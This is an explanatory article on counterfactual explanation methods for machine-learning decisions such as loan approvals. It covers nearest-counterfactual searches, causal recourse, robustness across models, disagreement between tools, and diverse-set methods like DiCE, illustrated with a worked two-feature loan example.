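# What counterfactual explanation tools can and cannot examine: single nearest answers, missing labels and unsupported models

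## What a counterfactual explanation tool does

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that receives a different, specified output from the same model. A model is any program that turns a description of a case into a score or a decision. Most of the literature concerns models that a computer has fitted to past cases and that are too complicated for anyone to follow by reading them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a refused loan. The applicant earned £30,000 a year, and the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000. This tells the applicant something about the decision without requiring them to know how the model works inside.

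That paper made the approach widely known, but the idea is a little older. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the category a program assigns to a document. They worked on web pages that advertisers want to avoid. Deleting six words from one page, including "welcome", "enter" and "adult", changed its category from adult to non-adult. Wachter and colleagues called this the closest machine-learning work to their own, but objected that a method for deleting words does not carry over easily to continuous quantities such as income.

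### The general problem

The running example is an invented loan model that takes two numbers, income I and savings S, both in fixed units, and computes the score 2I + S − 10. The bank approves applicants who score zero or above. An applicant with I = 3 and S = 2 scores 6 + 2 − 10 = −2, so the bank refuses. Raising either income to 4 or savings to 4, with the other unchanged, would bring the score to exactly 0, and the bank would approve. Both (4, 2) and (3, 4) are therefore counterfactuals for this applicant, and there are infinitely many others.

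A tool that searches for such cases needs a model, a case, a desired output, a distance measure, and some limits on what may change. The usual way to put these together is as an optimisation problem:

> minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ A

- **x** is the original case, here the pair (3, 2), and **x′** is a candidate replacement for it.
- **f** is the model, which stays fixed throughout. At present f(x) is "refuse".
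- **y′** is the desired output, "approve".
- **d** is a rule that gives the distance between two cases as a single number. Adding up the absolute changes is one such rule, and the choice of rule can decide which answer comes out.
- **A** is the set of allowed cases, and "x′ ∈ A" means that x′ belongs to it.

In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) reviewed more than fifty papers and stated the problem in nearly this form. They noted that it also applies when the model predicts a quantity instead of a category. The condition on f is then that the prediction must fall in an interval the user chooses. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) report that most existing tools define a counterfactual as the closest input with a different outcome, but differ in what they mean by "closest".

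The set A is easy to overlook. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, with race coded as 0 or 1. When they searched with no limits, the counterfactual for the first student in their table had a race of 0.3, and others had negative values. Because these values are impossible, they fixed race at 0 or 1, ran the search once for each value and kept the closer result.

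They did not solve the problem above directly, either. They softened the condition on f into a penalty:

> minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f returns a score and y′ is the target score. λ (lambda) sets how heavily missing the target counts, and the search raises it step by step until the output is close enough to the target. The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that it keeps the model fixed and adjusts the data.

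If the target score in the running example is 0 and the distance is the sum of absolute changes, then with λ = 1 the best x′ has an income of 3.875 and a score of −0.25, which is still a refusal. With λ = 10, the income is 3.9875 and the score is −0.025. As λ grows, the income approaches 4 but never reaches it, so somebody has to choose a tolerance or aim for a score slightly above 0. The lecture slides *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs)*, from Interpretable Machine Learning, list the lack of any principled way to set λ as one of the method's weaknesses.

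### What makes a counterfactual a good one

The first criterion is validity, which means that the changed input gets the desired output. The case (4, 2) is valid, but (3.9875, 2) is not, even though it looks close. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, a benchmark of counterfactual methods, measure validity as the share of a method's answers that reach the target.

Proximity is how far the changed input lies from the original, and sparsity is how few features changed. Researchers usually measure proximity with a distance like d. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) measures sparsity by counting the features that differ, so a lower number means a sparser answer. The two measures can favor different answers. Suppose an applicant could get the loan through either one large rise in income or small changes to five other features. The rise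 in income is the sparser answer, but the five small changes may well be closer to the original input.

A counterfactual is plausible if the changed input resembles cases that occur in the data. In the running example, (0, 10) is valid because ten units of savings make up for having no income. If the bank has never had an applicant like that, the answer is correct about the model but of little use. Checking plausibility also requires a collection of known cases. Guidotti, in *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*, requires the new values to stay within the range of those cases and the changed input not to be an outlier among them. Furman and colleagues fit a second model to the data and use it to estimate how likely the changed input is.

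Diversity, unlike the other four, describes a set of answers. It is how much the counterfactuals a tool offers for one case differ from each other. Guidotti contrasts three answers that all name an income of about $15,000 with three that name a higher income, owning a car and paying off other debts. The second set gives the applicant more to choose from. According to Guidotti, most tools return only one answer, so diversity does not apply to them. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* uses "diversity" differently, to describe the features changed within a single counterfactual.

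Furman and colleagues ran 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that each was strong on some measures and weak on others. The method that gave the closest answers tended to put them where real cases are rare, while two others gave likelier cases that were farther away. Their classification results come from only two kinds of model, logistic regression and a standard neural network, so the exact ranking may not hold for others, but the conflict itself looks more general. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) reports a comparison of eight algorithms on 140 datasets, in which greater plausibility often meant less diversity, especially where the variables were strongly related. For example, if savings closely follow income in the bank's records, an answer that raises savings alone will look odd, and ruling out such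 answers removes most of the alternatives.

### Explaining, advising and auditing

People use counterfactuals for at least three purposes, often without distinguishing between them. The first is to explain a decision that a model has already made. The second is to advise a person on recourse, the literature's term for a set of changes that the person can actually make to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. The third is to examine the system itself, as an auditor would.

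Counterfactuals are attractive as explanations because they concern the decision and not just the score. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) stress this contrast with the more common method of ranking features by how much each contributed to a score. In their hiring example, adding the programming language Python to a CV would have won the applicant an interview, although Python ranked below other features in importance. Changing one of those higher-ranked features might have made no difference. In the loan example, income contributes 6 points to the score and savings 2, but these figures do not show the applicant that one more unit of income would have been enough.

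Recourse requires more information than a counterfactual provides. Karimi and colleagues distinguish the profile that would have got the loan from the actions that would have led to that profile. A counterfactual identifies the profile, but finding the actions also requires knowing how the features affect one another in the world, and the loan model doesn't contain that information. Suppose that each extra unit of income brings an extra unit of savings. The applicant then needs only two thirds of a unit more income, because the added savings make up the rest, so the advice "raise your income by one" overstates the raise needed.

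Recourse also requires tighter limits on which features may change. In one of the survey's examples, a Middle Eastern doctoral student is refused a US visa. A similar student from another country might well get one, so a counterfactual that changes the birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it.

An auditor may want that counterfactual. If changing only the birthplace changes the decision, the auditor has learned something important about the system, and a tool set up for recourse would have ruled the answer out in advance. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) make a similar distinction in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. They argue that explanations for an audit should be as faithful to the model as possible, while recommendations for recourse have to be selective and take the person's situation into account. The preference for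 sparse answers may not carry over to audits either. The Interpretable Machine Learning slides call sparsity desirable for end-users but not for auditors looking for bias.

A person may also want to contest a decision, a use that falls between recourse and audit. König and colleagues group contesting with auditing. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, keep it separate because contesting concerns one past decision, whereas whether an institution should use a model at all concerns everyone subject to it. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The first fact serves as a recommendation, and the second gives him grounds for complaint. Because the features that matter for a complaint are mostly ones people cannot change, Huang and Grote conclude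 that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes. This seems right, and it means that judging whether a tool's answer is good requires knowing what the answer is for.

### Labels, models and data

A supervised model learns from examples with ground-truth labels, the recorded correct answers for each case. A bank might train one on past loans, each marked as repaid or not. An unsupervised model learns without such labels. Examples include a program that groups similar customers and a program that flags unusual payments.

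The predicted label is the model's output, and it differs from the ground-truth label whenever the model is wrong. A refused applicant may have no ground-truth label, because the bank never made the loan and so never found out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The optimisation problem above includes only the predicted label.

This matters most for advice, since a change can improve the prediction without improving the actual outcome. In an example from König and colleagues, a car insurer's model predicts lower risk for minivan drivers because careful drivers tend to own minivans. A driver who buys a minivan gets a better prediction but doesn't drive any more carefully.

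Most tools take tabular data as input, with rows and named columns such as income, age and savings. A model receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values, and nobody can use an explanation like "raise pixel 4,017".

Tools also differ in the kind of model they can search. Some follow gradients, so they need a differentiable model, such as a neural network, whose output changes smoothly with its input. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input moves, and it shows which way to adjust the inputs. In the loan example, the score has a gradient of 2 for income and 1 for savings, so a unit of income raises the score twice as much as a unit of savings. The decision has no useful gradient because it stays at "refuse" until the score reaches zero and then jumps. A tool that follows gradients therefore needs access to the score.

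A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, pools the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a case through a series of yes-or-no tests (is income above 3.5?). The ensemble's output changes in steps, so a small change to the input usually doesn't affect it.

Whatever the model's type, the person running the tool may have only black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see its internals. For example, if the bank let people fill in its online form repeatedly, someone could hold savings at 2, enter incomes of 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and see the refusal change to an approval at 4 without learning the formula.

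## Why the single nearest counterfactual falls short

The refused applicant in the running example has an income of 3 and savings of 2, and infinitely many other combinations would have got them the loan. Most tools report only the nearest one. Some tools search existing cases for it, and others construct a new case that may match nobody in the data.

### Looking up an existing case

Google's What-If Tool is a free program for examining models. The user loads a dataset and selects a case, and the tool finds the most similar case in that dataset for which the model makes a different prediction (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019, *The What-If Tool*). The tool needs only black-box access, because the search relies on nothing from the model except its predictions for the loaded cases.

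To compare two cases, the tool divides the difference in each numerical feature by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. Otherwise, a difference of 1,000 in income would far outweigh a difference of one in years of work. For a category such as occupation, the distance is zero if the two cases match. If they don't, it is the probability that two cases picked at random from the dataset would match, so a mismatch counts for more when most cases share the same value. The tool then combines the features using either the L1 distance, the default, which adds up the differences, or the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

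The What-If Tool's *Find a Counterfactual* guide adds that users who run the tool in a programming notebook can supply their own distance measure. It also explains that, for models that predict a quantity, a case counts as a counterfactual if its prediction differs by more than a threshold, by default one standard deviation of the predictions.

Suppose the bank's files contain three approved applicants, at (4, 3), (3, 5) and (6, 1). Their plain L1 distances from (3, 2) are 2, 3 and 4, so a lookup returns (4, 3). This case is plausible because it belongs to a real person, but that person has one unit more savings than the refused applicant would need at that income. The answer depends on who is in the files, and it can include differences that played no part in the decision.

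Wexler and colleagues give an example from their neural network, which predicted from census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. It gave a low prediction for someone with $3,411 in capital gains. The most similar person with a high prediction was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains. Taken as advice, this would mean giving up the gains. Yet when the user raised them to $20,000, the prediction also became high. The network had learned that small gains go with low incomes, while people with no gains or large ones may well have high incomes. The nearest case was correct about the model and would be useful for debugging it, but by itself it was misleading.

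### Constructing a new case

The method of Wachter and colleagues constructs its answer by minimising the penalty formula from the previous section. That formula leaves the distance d open. They suggest the L1 distance, with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation, or MAD. To compute the MAD of income, one finds the median income, then how far each person's income lies from it, and then the median of those gaps. The distance is

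> d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the features. A few very rich applicants barely affect the MAD, although they could inflate a standard deviation. The L1 distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Wachter and colleagues call this a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task. Wexler and colleagues' census data needs such a refinement because about 90% of the people in it have capital gains of zero. The median and the MAD are therefore both zero, and the formula divides by zero.

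For a linear model there is no need to search, at least with the L2 distance. Such a model has the form f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights of the features. In the running example w is (2, 1) and b is −10. The cases that score exactly zero form a straight line, and the shortest route to a line meets it at a right angle, which here is the direction of w. Moving a distance t along w, so that x becomes x + tw, raises the score by t‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. To bring the score to zero, t must equal −f(x)/‖w‖², so

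> x′ = x − f(x)w / ‖w‖²

The applicant's score is −2 and ‖w‖² is 4 + 1 = 5. The nearest counterfactual is therefore (3, 2) + (2/5)(2, 1) = (3.8, 2.4), whose score is 7.6 + 2.4 − 10 = 0.

The L1 distance gives a different answer. It adds up the changes, so the nearest solution puts the whole change into the feature that raises the score most per unit of distance. A unit of income adds 2 points and a unit of savings adds 1, so the answer is one more unit of income. If savings vary three times as much as income among the bank's applicants, and the tool divides changes in savings by 3 to allow for this, one unit of distance covers three units of savings. Those add 3 points, so the answer becomes two more units of savings.

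| Distance | Nearest counterfactual | Change |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | (3.8, 2.4) | 0.8 more income, 0.4 more savings |
| L1 | (4, 2) | 1 more income |
| L1, savings divided by 3 | (3, 4) | 2 more savings |
| L2, savings divided by 3 | (3.31, 3.38) | 0.31 more income, 1.38 more savings |

The model is the same in every row. The distance measure chose the advice.

This also happens with real data, and the differences can be much larger. Wachter and colleagues' network predicted below-average grades for a law student with a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. They looked for the nearest student with an average prediction. With an unscaled squared L2 distance, that student had a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends around 4, and an exam score of 20.6. Grade averages differ by a point or two and exam scores by tens of points, so without scaling, a change in grades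 adds very little to the distance. With scaled features, the answer was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. The L1 distance with MAD left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

Even with a fixed list of candidates, which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives five valid counterfactuals for an invented 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The one that changes the fewest features is a man earning €28,000. The one with the smallest L2 distance on rescaled features is a woman a year older, with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. Their L2 distances are 1.044 and 1.025, so a slightly different rescaling could have reversed the order. This is a problem for auditors because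 a lender that would rather not mention gender could defend either choice.

### What the change costs the person

These distances are a poor proxy for effort. Dividing by a feature's spread accounts for how much people differ, but that is weak evidence of how hard the feature is for any one person to change. Savings may vary widely among applicants because some of them inherited money, which doesn't help an applicant who didn't. Whether income or savings is easier to raise also depends on facts missing from the bank's data, such as whether the applicant expects a promotion or has a relative who would give them money.

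Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe this as a disconnect between the features in a model and actions in the real world. To make up for it, whoever sets up the tool has to make subjective choices on the applicant's behalf. Wachter and colleagues recognised part of the problem in 2017, noting that a single counterfactual may depend on a fact that is correct and that the person cannot change, even when some other change would have worked. They proposed offering several different counterfactuals.

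A single nearest counterfactual is still useful because it tells the applicant the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, and it is easy to check. Anyone with access to the model can enter an income of 4, leave the other inputs unchanged and see whether the model approves the application.

Wachter and colleagues also point out that a counterfactual helps people find mistakes in their data. If the bank recorded an income of 3 when the true figure was 4, an applicant who is told "you would have been approved at 4" can see that the mistake is why they were rejected. How hard it would be to raise their income is irrelevant here, because they can correct the record with a letter whichever feature is wrong.

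### When one change brings another

A rise in income can also raise savings, and a counterfactual that ignores this overstates the increase in income needed. Suppose each extra unit of income adds half a unit of savings. Each unit of income then raises the score by 2.5 instead of 2, so the applicant needs only 2/2.5 = 0.8 units of income rather than the full unit in the L1 answer.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, build such effects into the search. They look for the cheapest set of actions instead of the nearest case:

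> minimise cost(A) over A, subject to f(x_A) = y′

A is a set of interventions, each of which sets a feature to a new value, and x_A is the case that results once the consequences have played out. Computing x_A requires a causal model, meaning equations for how the features affect each other. In the running example the equation is S = 0.5I + u, where u covers everything else that affects savings. The calculation goes as follows:

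1. Find u for this applicant. Savings are 2 and half the income is 1.5, so u is 0.5.
2. Set income to its new value, 3.8.
3. Recompute savings, which come to 1.9 + 0.5 = 2.4.

Raising income by 0.8 also adds 0.4 to savings, so the applicant ends up at (3.8, 2.4) after acting on income alone. By coincidence, this is also the L2 answer in the table. But an applicant who took the table's row as instructions might raise their income by 0.8 and then put aside another 0.4, on top of the 0.4 already added.

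The nearest counterfactual can take more effort to reach than a more distant one. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a person has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and a model approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the two changes together are just enough for approval. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each deliberate change by the feature's range. By that measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly, even though it leads to a case farther from where the person started.

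Ignoring side effects can also make the advice fail. Karimi and colleagues imagine rice farmers advised by a counterfactual explanation to plant at a higher altitude. Temperature falls by about one degree for every 100 metres climbed, so the predicted yield may not improve. In the loan example, suppose a better-paid job means living somewhere more expensive, and each extra unit of income reduces savings by one unit. The applicant raises their income to 4, their savings fall to 1, the score becomes −1, and the bank refuses again. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the features named in a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only when those features affect no others.

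They also compared the effort each approach required for 50 people with unfavourable predictions in a German credit dataset. Actions based on nearest counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than theirs when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual required being six years older, while their method required waiting one year and borrowing $800 less.

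Another of their proofs shows that the lowest-cost intervention can never cost more than a nearest counterfactual that works, as long as the causal model is right. So the direction of the result was certain in advance, and these figures add only its size. That size depends on a causal diagram that the authors assumed, equations they fitted to the data, and a cost measure that is no closer to anyone's real effort than the distances above.

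Wachter and colleagues left out causal models because they are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also argued that treating features as independent makes sense when people use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. I agree, since correcting a typing error in someone's income does not increase their savings. But a real raise usually does, so the argument doesn't extend to advice.

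### Close but strange

The nearest counterfactual can also be so close to the original input that it explains nothing. This problem is familiar in image recognition from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice but large enough to make a model misclassify them. Wachter and colleagues say that producing one is essentially the same task as finding a nearest counterfactual, and they cite DeepFool, a technique that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class.

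The formula for linear models helps show why this happens. Suppose the score must rise by 2. If the model has a single feature with a weight of 1, that feature must rise by 2. If it has 10,000 features with a weight of 1 each, ‖w‖² is 10,000 and each feature must rise by only 0.0002, a change too small to see in a photograph. Minimizing the L1 distance instead concentrates the change in fewer features, but the result may still be unlike any real case. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether the changed case is possible matters at least as much as how close it is.

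Accepting only plausible counterfactuals, the obvious remedy, can make it harder for people to learn how a system works. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) found this in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, although they had expected the restriction to help.

The participants played an online game in which they fed a group of aliens. In each of twelve rounds they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a good diet made the group grow. A hidden rule determined which diets were good. The second plant helped only if the amount of the fourth or fifth met a condition. After every second round, the participants saw diets that would have worked better than the ones they had just tried. One group of players saw the closest better diets. The other saw only diets that occurred in the model's training data, much like those a lookup in the What-If Tool would provide.

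Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74, after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers. Players who saw the closest diets did better as the game went on, but the groups differed significantly only in the last two rounds, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations, which are fairly large effects. The difference over the whole game was not significant. The more successful players were no better at naming the plants that mattered, and the two groups found the explanations about equally helpful.

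Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausibility didn't help the players because they had no idea what was normal in an alien zoo, and that a diet close to the player's own may have been easier to learn from. A bank customer has some idea of what is normal. The players also received new counterfactuals after every second round, could change the diet without penalty and saw the result within seconds. An applicant may get one counterfactual and spend two years acting on it. The experiment is good evidence that a series of nearest counterfactuals can teach people how a system responds, but it doesn't show that a single one is good advice.

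### Answers on the edge of approval

Two years is also long enough for the bank to change its model. A nearest counterfactual usually lies on the boundary between refusal and approval, because any case further inside would be farther away, so even a small change in the model can make it fail. Suppose the bank retrains its model on newer data and the score becomes 1.9I + 1.1S − 10. The case (4, 2) now scores −0.2, so an applicant who did exactly what the L1 answer required is refused again. The case (3.8, 2.4) also fails. The case (3, 4) happens to pass, with a score of 0.1.

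The same thing can happen without any delay. Often a bank could have trained several models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) examined how often one piece of advice satisfies a whole set of such models.

Jabbari used one artificial dataset and five real ones, which cover credit, income, bankruptcy and rearrest. For each dataset he built sets of linear models, neural networks, a mixture of the two, or decision trees, and kept only models whose accuracy was at most five percentage points below a reference model's. He then took people rejected by at least half of the models and looked for changes that would get each person accepted by every model. Features such as age and sex could not change, and the total change had to stay within a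 limit. A limit of 2 allows, for example, a change of two standard deviations in a single feature.

For the German credit data and a budget of 2, the success rates were as follows:

| Set of models | A single model, on average | Every model, with a separate change for each | Every model, with one shared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 linear models | 92.5% | 64.4% | 57.2% |
| 12 decision trees | 99.5% | 94.5% | 53.4% |

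With the trees, nearly everyone could satisfy each model separately, but for almost half of them no single change satisfied all twelve. The trees approve people in different regions of the data. With the linear models, most failures occurred because at least one of the 24 models could not be satisfied even on its own. For 24 neural networks, the computation could only narrow the share of people with a shared change to between 46% and 67%. For the trees, increasing the effort budget to 3 raised that share from 53.4% to 90.9%, and a budget of 5 raised it to 100%.

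Those figures show what is possible for any method. Jabbari also tested the smallest change that satisfies one particular tree, which is the usual nearest counterfactual. On the rearrest data, with five trees and a budget of 2, that change satisfied all five in 43.0% of cases. Jabbari's own method, which tries to raise the lowest score that any model gives, did so in 62.5%. With a budget of 10, the figures were 49.5% and 78.5%. The nearest counterfactual gains little from a larger budget because the search stops at the smallest change that satisfies its one tree.

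Another of Jabbari's tests shows the problem with having no margin even more clearly. He computed the nearest case that twelve neural networks would all accept, then tried it on 50 further networks with different starting values and selections of features. On the rearrest data with a budget of 3, all twelve original networks accepted the case for 92% of people, but there was nobody for whom all 50 new networks accepted it. His own method scored 92% on the original networks and 90% on the new ones. The test is harsh, since a single refusal out of 50 counts as failure and a real applicant faces one model at a time, but both methods faced it, so its harshness cannot explain the gap. Moving further past the boundary doesn't always work either. On the German data with a budget of 3, his method fell from 94% on the original networks to 20% on the new ones.

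Sets that mixed linear models and neural networks were usually harder to satisfy than sets of one type, especially on Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset. On that dataset, people under 40 succeeded less often than older people. With twelve trees and a budget of 1, the gap averaged 6.7 percentage points when a change had to satisfy a single tree, and was 29.5 points when it had to satisfy all twelve.

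An applicant who adds a safety margin by aiming for an income of 4.2 instead of 4 would pass both the current loan model and the retrained one, but has to earn more than the current model requires. If the bank promised to judge the second application by the current model, the extra effort would be wasted. Without such a promise, aiming for I = 4 is risky.

### Different tools, different answers

The counterfactual a person gets also depends on which tool someone ran. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, compared ten counterfactual methods, including the What-If Tool, on 40 tabular datasets. For each dataset, they trained a random forest and a neural network and explained 200 cases with every method.

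In one case, the model predicted an income below $50,000 for a 26-year-old widow. Two of the methods changed only her capital gains, to $8,614. Another changed her age to 50 and her capital gains to $28,533. The What-If Tool found a real person who differed from her in seven features, including race, occupation and country of origin. A method called SEDC produced a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who had never married but was listed as a wife. One method found no answer.

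Brughmans and colleagues measured the disagreement in two ways. The first is the share of features that at least one method left unchanged. It averaged 99.6%, so hardly any feature was changed in every answer for a case. However, two answers with no changed feature in common are enough to bring this share to 100%. The second, more informative measure is the share of features that at least one of the ten methods changed, which averaged 62% for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks.

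Some of this disagreement is expected, since six of the methods aim for plausible cases and the other four do not. But for those four, which aim only for small changes or few changes, the second measure was still 37% for the random forests and 36% for the neural networks. Both measures also ignore how much a feature changes, so two methods count as agreeing if one adds $100 to a person's income and the other adds $50,000.

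*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) also reports widely varying answers from ten counterfactual algorithms for one Australian credit applicant. More recently, Hinns and colleagues measured how much legitimate answers for the same case differ in closeness, plausibility and number of changes. These differences were often larger than the effect of deliberately picking a convenient answer. They also note that many methods do not search exhaustively, so a small change to a method's settings or random seed can give quite different results.

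Running the model again can confirm that each answer leads to approval, but it does not resolve such disagreements, because several incompatible answers may all pass that check. The applicant still has to decide which one to follow.

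## How tools generate several different options, and whether that helps

A lender that offers several ways to reverse a refusal does not have to guess which one suits the applicant. Suppose a bank has two equally common kinds of applicant and cannot tell them apart. For the first kind, raising income takes 1 unit of effort and raising savings takes 4. For the second kind, raising income takes 6 units and raising savings takes 2. If the bank recommends the same route to everyone, the average effort is 3.5 units for income and 3 for savings, so savings is the better choice. If it offers both, each applicant picks the easier one and the average falls to (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 units.

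Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, call this average the expected minimum cost, or EMC:

> EMC(S) = (1/M) Σᵢ min cost(x, s; Cᵢ), with the minimum over all options s in S

S is the set of options and x is the applicant's present case. C₁ to C_M are different possibilities for how hard each change would be for this person. The formula finds the easiest option under each possibility and averages the difficulty of those options.

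Adding an option can never raise the EMC, and it lowers the EMC only if the new option would have the lowest cost for at least one person. Being different from the other options is not enough to lower it.

The best set may also leave out the best single answer. Suppose a mixed route, with a little more income and a little more savings, costs everyone 2.5, making it the best single recommendation. Offering the separate income and savings routes as a pair still gives an average cost of 1.5, while the mixed route averages 1.75 when paired with income and 2.25 when paired with savings. A tool that finds the best single option and then adds to it can therefore end up with a worse set than a tool that chooses the options together.

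The formula assumes that applicants recognise their easiest option and take it. It also requires some idea of how hard each change is for people, which a lender seldom has. The most widely used tool does not consider difficulty and looks for options that differ widely from each other.

### Choosing the whole set at once

That tool is DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced together with free software. It extends the penalty formula of Wachter and colleagues from one answer to k answers, c₁ to c_k, and adjusts them all at the same time:

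> minimise (1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

As before, the first two terms penalise missing the desired output and moving far from the original case. The last term is new and rewards spread. K is a table with k rows and k columns, and its entries are

> K_ij = 1/(1 + dist(c_i, c_j))

An entry is 1 when two answers are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The determinant, det(K), reduces the table to one number. With two answers, it is 1 − K₁₂². If they are 0.1 apart, K₁₂ is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 and the determinant is about 0.17. At a distance of 1, K₁₂ is 0.5 and the determinant is 0.75. At a distance of 9, the determinant is 0.99. Most of the reward therefore comes from separating near-duplicates, and moving distant answers further apart adds very little.

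In the loan example, two copies of the answer (4, 2), which lies at an L1 distance of 1 from the applicant, have a determinant of 0. Replacing one copy with (3, 4), at a distance of 2, raises the average distance from 1 to 1.5. The two answers are 3 apart, so the determinant rises to 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying various values. With those weights, the copies score 0.5 and the mixed pair scores 0.75 − 0.94 = −0.19. Lower is better, so DiCE would rank the mixed pair above the copies. Because the determinant never exceeds 1, greater spread can justify at most two extra units of average distance under these weights.

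A determinant is 0 whenever two answers are identical, an advantage over a simpler measure, the average distance between pairs of answers. For example, three answers on a line at 0, 0 and 10 have the same average distance, 6.7, as three at 0, 5 and 10, but the first set has a determinant of 0 and the second 0.94. A third measure is the share of features that differ between two answers, however large the differences are.

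For its yloss term, DiCE uses max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's raw score for approval, instead of the squared error that Wachter and colleagues used. With a target probability of 1, squared error keeps pulling an answer further into the approval region after the model has approved it, which makes the changes needlessly large. DiCE's penalty falls to zero once s reaches 1, which for an ordinary neural network means an approval probability of about 73%. Many of DiCE's answers should therefore lie slightly inside the approval region and be less fragile than answers exactly on the boundary.

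DiCE starts from k random cases and follows the gradient for up to 5,000 steps, so this version needs a differentiable model. It can then undo small changes to numerical features, one at a time, as long as the model still predicts the desired outcome. The user can fix some features in advance or limit their range.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets, asking for up to ten answers per case. Nearly all of DiCE's answers were valid and distinct. An alternative, running a single-answer search from several random starting points, became less reliable as more answers were requested. On COMPAS, a dataset about rearrest in the United States, most of the ten answers from this repeated search were duplicates or invalid. However, DiCE's answers were farther from the original cases.

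Four answers for a woman in US census data show what such a set can look like. She was 22 and single, had finished high school and worked 45 hours a week in a service job, and the model predicted an income of at most $50,000. The answers that reversed the prediction were:

- a married man of 65 with a master's degree
- a self-employed woman of 34 with a doctorate
- a married woman of 47 with a white-collar job and a 33-hour week
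- a married woman of 22 with a professional degree and a 57-hour week

The answers vary, but only the last one keeps her age the same, and it requires a professional degree that few people have at 22. Mothilal and colleagues expect users or experts to hold constant the features that cannot change, and they suggest filtering out answers that break known causal rules, such as a higher degree at a lower age.

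Answers like these may be less of a problem when the goal is to explain a model rather than advise a person. Mothilal and colleagues simulated a reader with a simple program that gives each new case the decision of the nearest case it has seen, either the original or one of the counterfactuals. With at most ten counterfactuals, the program predicted the model's decisions on cases near the original about as accurately as LIME, a popular method that fits a simple formula to 5,000 sampled cases. People may not generalise this way, and the researchers offer the test as preparation for experiments with people, not as a replacement.

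### Ruling out changes already used

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) finds the options one after another. Wachter and colleagues, including Russell, had earlier suggested that searches from different starting points might reach different answers. This cannot work for a linear model, because their formula then has only one minimum and every search ends there.

Russell's method writes the problem as an integer programme, which means minimising a linear formula under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Standard software can solve such problems. The method works only for linear models but handles awkward data well. In one credit dataset, the field for months since the last missed payment holds either a number of months or a code such as −7 or −8, meaning something like "no usable record". A search that treats the codes as numbers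 would consider −7 and −8 one month apart. Russell gives each code its own yes-or-no variable and requires the field to hold either one code or an ordinary number, so the answer always corresponds to a possible entry in the original table.

The method gets different answers by forbidding changes it has already used. If an answer changed a number, later answers must not change that number, though they may switch the field to a code. If an answer switched a field to a code, later answers must not use that code. The method drops any new rule that would leave no solution. The search stops when it produces the same answer twice in a row.

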